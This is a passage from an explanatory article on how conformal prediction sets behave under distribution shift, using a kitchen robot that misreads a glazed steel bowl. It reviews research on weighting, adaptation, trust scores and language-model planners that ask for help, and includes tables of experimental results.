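| Above 1, up to about 2.18 | 0.71 (18th score) | Heating only |
| Above 2.18, up to about 3.35 | 0.80 (19th score) | Heating only |
| Above about 3.35 | Infinite | All five options |

In the last row, the robot asks for help even though the model gives heating the bowl a confidence of 0.93. The weight depends on the input, not on the model's confidence, so the method can treat two bowls differently even when the model is equally confident about both. With 400 calibration examples of weight 1, the new input would need a weight above about 71 to have the same effect, because any given weight is a smaller share of a larger total.

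Correct weights still guarantee coverage only on average over the new mix of cases. Suppose steel bowls are 1 percent of calibration cases and 10 percent of cases in use. Each steel bowl then has a weight of 10, and every other input has a weight of about 0.91. Among 400 calibration examples, the 4 steel bowls have a total weight of 40 and the 396 others have 360. A new steel bowl adds its own weight of 10, so the others make up 360/410 of the total, or 88 percent. This is more than the 85 percent target, so the threshold comes from the score of an ordinary example and the robot heats the bowl. Weighting restores average coverage to the target, but the sets can still miss every steel bowl.

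If steel bowls made up 20 percent of cases in use, the misread examples would have enough weight to determine the threshold. The set would then include the correct action, but this would also cause the usual needless questions about plastic bowls.

### Where the weights come from

Someone has to estimate the likelihood ratio, commonly by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from inputs collected in use and converting its odds into weights. This requires a sample of inputs from the new setting, but not the correct answers for them. If the engineer collects that sample before the first steel bowl arrives, the sample contains no evidence that such bowls have become more common.

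The ratio is undefined for an input that calibration could never have produced, because its denominator is zero. The theorem therefore assumes that every input possible in use was also possible in calibration. A programmer could give such an input an infinite weight, which would make the robot ask, but the software would first have to detect that calibration could not have produced it.

Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, observe that the weights are rarely known in practice and propose a way to allow for errors in them. They study numerical outcomes, for which conformal methods return a band of possible probability distributions instead of a set of options. They set lower and upper limits around each estimated weight and widen the band to allow for every combination of weights within those limits. If the limits contain the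 true weights with a given probability, the widened band contains a calibrated forecast with at least that probability. In simulations, the bands narrowed as the samples grew.

In the kitchen example, a similar precaution would be to use the upper limit on the new input's weight. If the estimated weight is 2 and could be wrong by a factor of two, the upper limit is 4, which exceeds 3.35, so the robot would ask. But if the estimator misclassifies the steel bowl as ceramic and returns a weight of 1 with narrow limits, the robot still heats the bowl.

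### Adapting without labels

Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, avoid estimating a likelihood ratio and use the model's own uncertainty to judge how far the data have shifted. They measure it by the entropy of the confidences:

h(x) = − sum over options of f(x)_y × log f(x)_y

Entropy, h, is 0 when one option has all the confidence and highest when all options are equal. The method computes h for a collection of unlabeled new inputs and takes the 1 − ε quantile. It multiplies every confidence by this quantile, or by 1 if the quantile is below 1, and then applies the original cut-off. A stronger version uses the square of the quantile. Both versions produce larger sets wherever the model is generally unsure, but the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

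Confident misreadings have low entropy, so they do not trigger this adjustment. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.99 for the scene with two plastic bowls, 0.44 for the single plastic bowl and 0.34 for the steel bowl. If the new inputs were all scenes like these, the multiplier would stay at 1 and no set would change. Even the highest possible entropy for five options, about 1.61, would lower the cut-off only from 0.38 to 0.24, or to 0.15 with squaring. The option of leaving the steel bowl on the counter has a confidence of 0.03, so it would still be outside the set.

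A second method uses this scaling and also updates the network's parameters during use to reduce entropy on the new inputs. It gives more weight to inputs on which the network is already confident, so if the network has misread some of them, the updates could reinforce those errors.

Kasa and colleagues tested both methods on several collections of images with a coverage target of 90 percent. The table gives coverage and average set size for three variants of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, using the combined method with squared scaling:

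| Test images | Ordinary conformal sets | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same classes (ImageNet-V2) | 81%, 2.5 options | 91%, 8.7 options |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 50%, 3.4 options | 80%, 16.1 options |
| Photographs chosen because networks misclassify them (ImageNet-A) | 3%, 3.4 options | 30%, 10.1 options |

The adaptation was enough for the mild shift but not for the photographs chosen to mislead a network. It worked better on some visibly degraded images. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, coverage was 7 percent with ordinary sets, 38 percent with squared scaling alone, and 84 percent with the combined method.

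The comparison also included methods that receive the correct label after every prediction and use it to adjust the threshold. When image corruption increased gradually, four of them maintained 90 percent coverage, with average set sizes of 101 to 417 classes. The combined method reached 88 percent without labels, with an average set size of 22. A household robot could not easily use the label-based methods, because after it acts on a singleton, it learns the correct action only if someone notices a mistake and reports it.

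### Auditing the model with new labels

Zhou and colleagues use only a limited number of labels, collected in advance. They keep the original classifier and train a second one, the audit model, to predict whether the first will be right on a given input. The engineer collects labeled examples from the population in which the system will work, then uses half to train the audit model and the other half to set the thresholds.

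In the experiments, the audit model received the original confidences, the input's features, and measures of how far the input lay from the old training data. One version of the method replaces the original confidences with new ones based on the audit. Another groups cases by how reliable the audit model rates them and calibrates each group separately.

The tests used between 200 and 5,000 labeled examples for simulated data and between 200 and 2,000 for images. They also show how ordinary conformal sets behave when the new population is already in the calibration data, so that marginal coverage holds. The target was 90 percent, and the ranges span the different calibration sizes:

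| Test | Possible answers | Coverage, all cases | Average set size, all cases | Coverage, least reliable cases | Average set size, least reliable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 5 | 89–90% | 1.19–1.24 | 45–47% | 1.42–1.45 |
| Tumor images from two hospitals | 2 | 89–90% | 1.03–1.04 | 18–28% | 1.08–1.13 |
| Small photographs, some with very low contrast | 10 | 90% | 1.92–1.97 | 44–49% | 3.43–3.71 |

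The hard cases in the simulation are a poor model of the steel bowl case. Their correct answers are random, so no classifier could do better than guessing, and their inputs resemble the training inputs. A robot facing a steel bowl has a correct action available but fails to identify it.

The tumor images come closer. The original classifier was trained on one hospital's slides, and 10 percent of the new population came from another hospital, where patients, staining and equipment differ. On the least reliable cases, the sets averaged only slightly more than one option and usually missed the right answer. This is partly because the researchers grouped images by the classifier's accuracy on the 50 most similar images in a separate labeled sample. In the worst group that accuracy averaged 17 percent, so small sets were bound to miss often. The result still shows that sets can remain small where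 a classifier is usually wrong, while overall coverage stays on target. The sets for the low-contrast photographs did grow, though not enough.

On the tumor images, auditing with 2,000 labeled examples raised coverage of the least reliable cases from 24 percent with ordinary sets to between 86 and 90 percent across its three versions. The version that replaces confidences did so with sets averaging only 1.32 options. In a two-answer task, if the classifier is probably wrong, the other answer is probably right, so the audited set can contain just the answer that the classifier rejected. A robot with five options would gain less, since learning that heating the bowl is probably wrong leaves four others.

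With 200 labeled examples, the three versions reached between 41 and 75 percent. Half of the examples trained the audit model, and only about 10 of those would have come from the new hospital. Retraining the classifier on the same 200 examples did better on the least reliable cases, reaching 86 percent, but produced larger sets overall. Someone preparing a robot for glazed steel bowls in this way would need to collect examples of the bowls, or of objects that cause similar failures, and label the right action for each.

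### Retraining on each candidate answer

All the methods so far use split conformal prediction, which keeps the model fixed while calculating the prediction set for a new input. Full conformal prediction instead retrains the model for each possible answer. It adds the new input to the data with that answer marked as correct, retrains, and checks whether the answer scores well enough compared with the other examples. The prediction set contains every answer that passes.

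*What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh et al., 2026) shows that full conformal prediction, which retrains the model with each candidate label for the new input, produces larger sets where data are sparse. If many labeled examples lie near the input, retraining with a wrong label barely changes the model's confidence in that label. If none lie nearby, the model can fit any label it is given, so wrong labels enter the set too. Split conformal prediction doesn't retrain on candidate labels, so its sets don't reflect how easily the model would change its answer.

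The paper calls the rise in an option's confidence its formability, Φ, and relates it to epistemic uncertainty. In Bayesian training, the result is not a single model but a range of plausible ones, each weighted by how well it fits the data and the prior assumptions. Let p be the confidence that a plausible model gives the option. Adding the new input with that option marked as correct shifts weight toward models that already favored it, and the average confidence rises by

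Φ = Var(p) / E(p)

where E(p) is the average of p before retraining and Var(p) its variance across the plausible models.

In the steel-bowl scene, the average confidence in leaving the bowl on the counter is 0.03. If every plausible model gives it 0.03, the variance is zero, so retraining changes nothing and the robot heats the bowl. Suppose instead that models with 95 percent of the weight give it 0.005 and the rest give it 0.505. The average is still 0.03, but retraining raises it to about 0.43. If the cut-off stays near 0.38, the set includes both leaving the bowl on the counter and heating it, so the robot asks. Full conformal prediction can therefore distinguish two situations with the same original confidences if some plausible models disagree with the misreading.

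Zargarbashi and colleagues illustrate the effect with three overlapping groups of simulated points. They trained a simple classifier on three examples per group, with 42 more for calibration. For a new point in a dense area, retraining raised the confidence in wrong labels by at most 0.13. For a point far from all calibration examples, it raised the confidence in every label by about 0.3 to 0.4, and all three labels entered the set.

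This experiment does not reproduce a confident error. In a related test, the same kind of classifier gave nearly equal confidence to all three labels for points far from the data. A network that remains 93 percent confident about an unfamiliar object is a harder case, because retraining must lower that confidence before another label can enter the conformal set.

Full conformal prediction, like the split method, needs exchangeability for its coverage guarantee. Larger sets in sparse areas are a useful side effect, but they do not guarantee coverage for novel inputs. The formula for Φ also assumes Bayesian training and uses the softmax confidence as the score. Applying the idea to ordinary networks assumes that each retraining finds the best fit.

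The method requires retraining the model once per option for every new input. A robot choosing among five options would need five retrainings at each step, or 50 during a ten-step task. To reduce computation in the image experiments, the researchers retrained only a small final network and left the large part that extracts visual features unchanged. For language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, they approximated each retraining with a single small update.

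On many image and graph benchmarks, a measure based on formability identified likely errors about as well as the best existing methods. How well it detected shifted data depended on the kind of shift, and it was weaker for Gaussian noise. The difference in size between full and split sets was a poor measure of uncertainty because it reflects only whether each option is in or out. The language-model tests used multiple-choice questions with four lettered answers, a format close to KnowNo's. In those tests, the entropy of the original confidences identified errors better than formability did. The researchers suspect their approximation was too crude.

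Leaving the feature extractor unchanged can also make the steel bowl's error harder to correct. If the steel bowl's features closely resemble those of ceramic bowls, it lands in a dense area of feature space, where the ceramic examples make it harder to retrain the model to leave the steel bowl on the counter.

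## When classifiers are confident on unfamiliar inputs, and what happens to their prediction sets

The glazed steel bowl is a problem only because the model gives the wrong action a confidence of 0.93. Most research on how real networks respond to unfamiliar inputs uses image classifiers, because they are easy to train on one standard image dataset and test on another. Confidence is usually lower on unfamiliar images, but for many of them it is as high as on familiar ones.

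### Inputs far from the training data

Many neural networks alternate between layers that multiply their inputs by learned weights and add constants, and a function called ReLU that replaces negative values with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that almost any such network becomes arbitrarily confident when its input moves far enough from the training data.

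For any input, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its value through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and the network is linear within each one.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The scaled input moves along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and later return to it. Since there are finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the raw output for each class k is

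f_k(αx) = α × m_k + a_k

where the slope m_k depends on the direction of x and a_k is a constant. The class with the steepest slope pulls away from all the others at a steady rate. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw outputs, so the confidence in that class approaches 1. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope, and these are vanishingly rare unless the network has learned identical weights for two classes.

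Consider a network that sorts bowls into ceramic and metal from a few sensor readings. Suppose that in the outermost region its raw outputs are 0.8α + 0.5 for ceramic and 0.3α + 1.0 for metal. The gap between them is 0.5α − 0.5, and the confidence in ceramic is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)):

| Scaling factor α | Output for ceramic | Output for metal | Gap | Confidence in ceramic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.50 |
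| 3 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 9.3 | 4.3 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 21 | 17.3 | 7.3 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The two classes tie at α = 1. At α = 21, the network's confidence in ceramic is 0.99995, though no training bowl produced readings this large. For any conformal threshold strictly between 0 and 1, the prediction set contains only ceramic once α is large enough. Temperature scaling only raises the α at which this happens. A temperature of 2 halves the logit gap and lowers the confidence at α = 21 to 0.993, but at α = 41 the confidence is 0.99995 again.

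Hein and colleagues tried this on four trained classifiers. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9 percent, which it always did. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

Multiplying the pixel values soon pushes them past the maximum an image file can hold, so no camera would produce most of these pictures. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not directly cover images. But when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, the classifier's confidence was still above 95 percent on at least 98.7 percent of the images.

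The same paper proves the opposite for radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples and approach zero far from all of them. Every class then has the same output, so each of five options would have a confidence of 0.20. That is below the cut-off of 0.38 in the kitchen example, so the prediction set would be empty and KnowNo's algorithm would ask for help.

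*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out another exception. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, keeps the outputs bounded, so confidence can't approach 1 in this way. Batch normalization does not prevent this, because its scale is fixed using the training data.

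Most language models normalize their activations at every layer, and their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which cannot be scaled up by a factor of 21. The theorem therefore does not explain why a language-model planner would be confident about a steel bowl.

For the networks it does cover, Rashid and colleagues add an extra class meaning "none of the known ones" and compute its output from the squares of the network's internal features. These squares eventually outgrow the outputs for the other classes, so inputs far enough from the training data are assigned to the extra class. This isn't guaranteed for inputs closer to the training data, and the method relies on training the extra class with a separate set of unfamiliar examples.

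### Nearby inputs with familiar features

A glazed steel bowl has the size, shape and color of many bowls in the training data, so it is not remote in this sense. The classifier misclassifies it for a different reason.

A classifier's layers reduce each image to a list of numbers called features, and the softmax uses only those features. Training favors features that separate the training classes and does little to preserve other information. If every glazed bowl in the training data was ceramic, the network could identify ceramic by the glaze alone, and it lost no accuracy on the training data by discarding the thickness of the rim. A glazed steel bowl with a thin rim then produces nearly the same features as a ceramic one and receives nearly the same confidence.

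If a familiar input and an unfamiliar one have identical final features, no measure of uncertainty computed from those features can distinguish them. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) calls this problem feature overlap, while *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) calls it feature collapse.

An experiment by Hein and colleagues shows that a remedy for remote inputs can leave nearby ones untouched. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to spread its confidence evenly over images of noise, including noise they had altered to make the classifier as confident as possible. The table gives the average top confidence:

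| Test images | Ordinary training | With the extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs of other things) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The extra training lowered confidence on plain noise to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes, and removed most of the confidence on house numbers. It did not lower confidence on photographs of other animals and objects, which share the most features with the training images.

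### Evidence that confidence falls

Even with ordinary training, that classifier was less confident on every unfamiliar collection than on images like those it was trained on. Pearce and colleagues investigated why confidence often works for detecting unfamiliar images, despite its poor reputation. Detection is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a lower confidence than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50 percent. Plain softmax confidence scores between 75 and 99 percent, depending on the data and the network, and methods designed to measure uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points.

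Their explanation is that a deep network acts as a filter. Its units respond to the patterns that distinguish the training classes, and an unrelated image contains few of these patterns or combines them oddly. For K classes, they summarize the effect in a simplified formula:

top confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−s × (1/(K − 1) + c)))

Here s is the strength of the final features, and c, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how well their combination matches that of the best-fitting class. With five classes, the classifier's confidence is 0.997 for a familiar image with s = 6 and c = 0.95, and 0.53 for an unrelated image with s = 2 and c = 0.5. Its confidence is also 0.997 for a glazed steel bowl whose features overlap with those of ceramic bowls, because the bowl has the same s and c as the familiar image.

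The formula is also consistent with the ReLU theorem, because scaling up the input raises s. Pearce and colleagues argue that this makes simple two-dimensional diagrams misleading, because the obvious way to produce an outlier in two dimensions is to magnify an ordinary point, while unfamiliar photographs are rarely magnified versions of familiar ones. To test this, they trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently all had digit-like features.

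They also estimated how much each kind of failure matters. They trained a network on each of five image collections in turn, using the other four as unfamiliar data. Confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 88.4 percent. A measure of how densely training examples fill the surrounding feature space reached 92.6 percent, so they attributed the 4.2-point difference to the way softmax treats features outside the training clusters. They attributed the remaining 7.4-point gap to a perfect score to feature overlap. That gap also includes any faults in the density measure, so overlap may account for less. It ranged from 0.5 points for handwritten digits to 17.5 for CIFAR-100.

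Networks pretrained on ImageNet almost eliminated both problems, with an average AUROC above 99 percent. But the task was separating subjects such as satellite images, pets and flowers, which is much easier than separating glazed steel from ceramic. Pearce and colleagues caution that confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data. Their familiar images were also mostly unambiguous. The 2024 review describes an experiment with many ambiguous images, in which softmax entropy took arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs and could not identify them.

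Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a broader pattern in eight datasets of images and text. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to drift toward a constant. This constant is close to the best prediction one could make without looking at the input, which for a classifier is the class proportions in the training data.

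The researchers traced the drift to the later layers, whose weights respond mainly to combinations of features that occur in training. An unfamiliar input only partly matches these combinations, so its signal weakens from layer to layer, leaving mostly the constants that the network adds regardless of the input.

This drift makes a robot cautious only if no single answer dominated the training data. If a classifier learned from five equally common actions, each would end up with a confidence of about 0.20, below the threshold of 0.62, and the prediction set in the kitchen example would be empty. If 70 percent of the training cases called for heating, heating would end up at about 0.70 and the set would contain only heating. The drift is also an average over whole datasets, so a classifier can remain confident on individual images.

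Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces moved its predictions toward the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it, toward higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise activated a feature the network had learned in training, even though it had never encountered such noise there.

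The researchers then used the drift to make a system more careful. In a ten-class task, the system earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 4 for a wrong one, and got 0 for declining to answer. As images become stranger, the predictions of a network trained to predict these rewards drift toward 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining, so the network declined more often. An ordinary classifier never declined because it always chose its top class. KnowNo's rule lies between the two because it takes account of low confidence. Like KnowNo, a third system in the experiment applied a cut-off to confidence. It also declined more often on strange images, but the researchers had adjusted its confidences using those same images.

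The more a classifier's confidence values on familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the less useful a drop in confidence is for triggering questions. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, Hein and colleagues set the confidence cut-off so that 95 percent of familiar images passed. About 78 percent of house-number images and 72 percent of CIFAR-100 photographs also passed. A robot with this cut-off would ask a question in one of every 20 familiar cases and in only about a quarter of unfamiliar ones. Hein and colleagues' digit classifier did better, with 12 percent of clothing images and 37 percent of handwritten letters passing.

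### Prediction sets on shifted photographs

In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) measured how such changes affect conformal sets. They calibrated six networks for 90 percent coverage on half of the ImageNet validation photographs, then applied the resulting thresholds to altered or newly collected images. Two of the networks were ResNets, an older convolutional design, and four were vision transformers from the ViT and DeiT families.

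Even small shifts pushed coverage below the guaranteed level. On ImageNet-V2, which was built to match the original photographs as closely as possible, coverage with the standard score was between 80 and 82 percent for all six networks.

The paper finds that sets generally grow under distribution shift, but its detailed results are less uniform. The table shows coverage and average set size for three of the networks, using the standard score. The values for noise and low contrast are averages over five severity levels.

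| Network | Original photographs | Gaussian noise | Low contrast | Art and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90%, 2.05 | 49%, 2.94 | 51%, 2.66 | 50%, 3.37 |
| DeiT-S | 90%, 1.42 | 73%, 1.67 | 80%, 1.61 | 51%, 1.39 |
| ViT-B | 90%, 1.19 | 73%, 1.16 | 68%, 1.04 | 58%, 0.95 |

ResNet-50's prediction sets grew on all three kinds of altered image, so novelty does not always lead to small sets. A robot using the model would probably ask more questions in unfamiliar surroundings. But the sets did not grow enough, and about half of them still missed the right class.

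ViT-B's sets shrank on average while its coverage fell by 17 to 32 points. The renditions show only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which might make sets smaller, but the low-contrast images show all 1,000, so the number of classes can't explain the smaller sets there. An average of 0.95 options means that at least 5 percent of the sets were empty, so a robot that asks for help on empty sets would catch some of these cases. ViT-B identified 65 percent of the low-contrast images correctly, compared with 36 percent for ResNet-50, but its set sizes were a weaker sign of its mistakes.

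Adaptive prediction sets, which add up confidences from the top of the ranking, grew more. For ViT-B, their average size rose from 4.6 options on the original photographs to 27 on the renditions, with 84 percent coverage. However, a few very long sets can raise the average even if most sets contain one option, and neither coverage nor average size shows how many sets held a single wrong class.

Later work confirms that coverage can fail under distribution shift. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested a vision transformer on 100 different mixtures of 26 image domains. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target on some mixtures, even though only the proportions of the domains changed. The paper's proposed methods met the target on all 100. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) again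 tested ResNet-50 on corrupted photographs and renditions. Its corrected method reached the target, but with sets so large that a robot using them would ask for help almost constantly.

### How calibration changes a cautious model

Conformal calibration can make a model more or less careful on unfamiliar inputs. *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage of Combining Split Conformal Prediction* (Scemama and Kapusta, 2023) compares conformal sets with uncalibrated sets built by the same rule as Simple Set, which adds options until their total confidence passes the target.

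A model is called overconfident if its uncalibrated prediction sets fall short of the target coverage on the calibration data. Calibration then loosens the threshold, which enlarges the sets on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones. If the uncalibrated sets exceed the target coverage, the model is called underconfident, and calibration tightens the threshold, which shrinks the sets on all inputs.

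The researchers trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 in five ways. One was ordinary training and another was an ensemble of five networks. The other three were Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible models and so tend to give softer confidences. With a target of 95 percent, the results on the calibration images were:

| Training method | Coverage, uncalibrated | Average size, uncalibrated | Average size, conformal |
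|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 1.38 | 2.12 |
| Ensemble | 95% | 1.76 | 1.72 |
| Variational inference | 99% | 2.97 | 1.85 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99% | 2.82 | 1.80 |
| Laplace approximation | 99% | 4.96 | 2.06 |

With the standard conformal score, calibration removed about one option from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo model's average prediction set. On familiar images this looks like an improvement, since coverage had been higher than necessary. On corrupted images, however, coverage fell by about 20 percentage points. The model trained with variational inference lost about 10 points for a similar reduction in set size.

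A test on medical images gave similar results. The researchers trained a network to identify organs in CT scans taken from one viewing direction and tested it on scans from another. For the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo model, calibration reduced the average prediction set on familiar scans from 1.87 options to 1.15, and coverage of the unfamiliar view dropped by about 21 percentage points. For the network with ordinary training, calibration with adaptive sets added about 0.3 options per set and raised coverage of the unfamiliar view by about 10 points.

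For a given model, the method with the largest sets on familiar data also had the best coverage on unfamiliar data. Calibrating a cautious planner to ask fewer questions in ordinary kitchens may therefore also remove questions it would have asked about a steel bowl. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results come from a single training run and the tests used corrupted pictures and a new viewing angle, not new kinds of object.

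### High confidence among wrong predictions

Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, examined which cases conformal sets miss when calibration and test images come from the same source. They grouped test images by the classifier's top confidence and by the rank of the correct class. Among wrong predictions, coverage fell as confidence rose. The pattern appeared in several large image collections, even after temperature scaling.

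Much of this follows from the score, a version of the adaptive score. Once the top confidence exceeds the threshold, no second class can enter the set, so if the top prediction is wrong, the set can't contain the correct class. The experiments also show that real classifiers make enough of these mistakes for the pattern to appear in practice.

Choosing a different temperature for each input does not necessarily solve this. Zhou and colleagues tested one such method, AdaTS, on a mix of 90 percent ordinary and 10 percent corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. Its sets reached 90 percent coverage overall but, like ordinary conformal sets, had lower coverage than that on the images where the classifier was unreliable.

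### Adjusting the threshold with a trust score

Kaur and colleagues can't use the rank of the correct class to adjust the threshold, because nobody knows the correct class of a new image. They replace it with a trust score, which other researchers introduced in 2018:

trust = (distance to the nearest training example of any other class) / (distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class)

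Before measuring distances, the method discards the most isolated training examples of each class. If a classifier labels a bowl ceramic, but the nearest ceramic example is 2 units away and the nearest steel one is 1 unit away, the trust score is 0.5. A low score suggests that the prediction is wrong.

The threshold then varies with both confidence and trust, so two images with the same confidence can have different thresholds. The program fits the threshold to the calibration scores as a polynomial in these two quantities. For a 90 percent target, it penalizes each unit the threshold falls below a score nine times as heavily as each unit it lies above one. About 90 percent of the scores therefore fall below the fitted threshold overall, and roughly the same share does at different levels of confidence and trust.

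To measure the gain, the researchers sorted test images by confidence and by the rank of the correct class and averaged how far coverage in each group was from 90 percent. A smaller gap is better. The tests used ImageNet, a collection of scenes called Places365, and a version of each in which some classes are rare:

| Dataset | Coverage gap, ordinary | Coverage gap, with trust score | Average set size, ordinary | Average set size, with trust score |
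|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 33.1 points | 23.7 points | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet, some classes rare | 19.9 points | 17.1 points | 50.4 | 58.6 |
| Places365 | 25.6 points | 22.1 points | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| Places365, some classes rare | 13.2 points | 11.8 points | 43.5 | 37.1 |

The gap narrowed in every case but remained large. It narrowed most on ImageNet, where the prediction sets became five times as large on average. On photographs of skin conditions, the method raised coverage for the skin type with the lowest coverage from 86 to 87 percent, without using skin-type labels.

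These tests did not include new kinds of image, for which the trust score has a weakness. The score is a ratio of distances, so it doesn't measure how far an object is from both classes. An object 20 units from the nearest ceramic example and 24 from the nearest steel one has a trust score of 1.2, the same as an object at distances of 5 and 6. At greater distances the ratio approaches 1. If every training bowl has a bowl of the other class within 4 units, an object 100 units from the nearest ceramic example has a score between 0.96 and 1.04. The method treats it like a bowl on the border between ceramic and steel. That may enlarge the set somewhat, but a borderline bowl close to the training data would get the same adjustment.

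Feature overlap causes the opposite error. If the program measures distance using the network's features, the glazed steel bowl might be 1 unit from the nearest ceramic example and 3 units from the nearest steel one. Its trust score would then be 3, which would mark the wrong prediction as reliable.

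## Tests of language-model planners that ask for help

Roboticists have tested the conformal help rule with language-model planners in simulation, on robot arms and in a kitchen. Most of these trials use ambiguous instructions about familiar objects. Only a few test novel inputs by using objects or scenes missing from the calibration set.

### KnowNo's own trials

The best results for the rule come from Ren and colleagues, who drew their calibration and test scenarios from the same distribution. In simulation, a robot arm faced a table with three blocks and three bowls, and each instruction was vague about the object, the number of blocks or the position. The researchers ran 200 trials of each method in each setting, with a target success rate of 85 percent, and KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. With 200 trials, a success rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points,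 so the simulation could not reveal small departures from the guarantee.

Ensemble Set, one of the competing methods, used votes instead of the model's stated confidence. It asked the model the same question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt each time, and used each option's share of the votes as its confidence. In some scenarios the model never chose the correct option, so that option had a confidence of zero and lowering the target error rate did not add it to the set. A model with a 14 percent chance of choosing correctly on each attempt would miss 20 times in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so new examples in the prompt probably seldom corrected these mistakes.

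The trials on real robots used the same procedure. The last two rows of the table show other language models, which the researchers tested on the kitchen scenarios without a robot:

| Test | Target | Correct plans | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 92% |
| Two-armed robot, every instruction ambiguous | 85% | 84% | 92% |
| Kitchen robot, PaLM-2L | 85% | 87% | 67% |
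| Kitchen scenarios, PaLM-2L tuned to follow instructions | 85% | 86% | 67% |
| Kitchen scenarios, GPT-3.5 | 85% | 87% | 86% |

Without help, the planner's top choices gave a correct plan in 41 percent of the food-sorting trials and 62 percent of the kitchen trials. Much of the success in the table therefore came from people's answers. Relying on help was reasonable for the food-sorting arm, because the prompt included only some of the person's preferences, which weren't enough to determine where every item belonged.

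Simple Set, the uncalibrated method, matched KnowNo's rate of correct plans but asked for help in 81 percent of the kitchen trials and in all of the food-sorting trials. The researchers had to set Simple Set's nominal error rate at 42 percent for it to match KnowNo on the food-sorting task. At the intended 25 percent, it asked for help at 87 percent of the steps. The planner's raw confidences were unreliable in this task too, but here they led to too many questions.

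### A worse model that still met its target

GPT-3.5 produced as many correct plans as PaLM-2L despite its bias against the letters A and B. Calibration compensated for the bias by including more options in the sets. Their average size rose from 2.22 to 2.50, and the planner asked more questions.

Suppose GPT-3.5 gives the correct option a confidence of only 0.05 whenever that option is labeled A, which happens in a fifth of the scenarios. Of 400 calibration examples, 80 then have a score of 0.95. If the other scores are lower, these 80 rank 321st to 400th. With a tolerated error rate of 15 percent, the threshold is the 341st smallest score, so it rises to 0.95 and the set includes every option with a confidence of at least 0.05. The robot asks for help much more often, but the set now includes the correct option even when it is labeled A.

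The correction works because the software shuffles the options before assigning letters. The correct option is therefore labeled A about as often in use as in calibration, and the calibration scores reflect how much harm the bias does. However, a mistake about glazed steel bowls does not affect the calibration scores if no calibration scene contained such a bowl.

*CoFineLLM* reports a more extreme case. Before fine-tuning, the small language model Gemma3-1B gave high confidence to a wrong action in every validation question. To reach 95 percent coverage, calibration put all six possible actions in every set, so the planner asked for help at every step and never acted on its own. Calibration can therefore compensate even for a planner that is always confidently wrong, as long as the errors appear in the calibration data.

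### AmbiK: clear and ambiguous versions of the same task

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of these planners on ambiguous instructions. It contains 1,000 pairs of written kitchen tasks, each with a clear task and an ambiguous version for the same kitchen. Language models drafted the tasks, and people checked and corrected them. A kitchen holds about 23 objects on average, compared with three or four in KnowNo's scenes.

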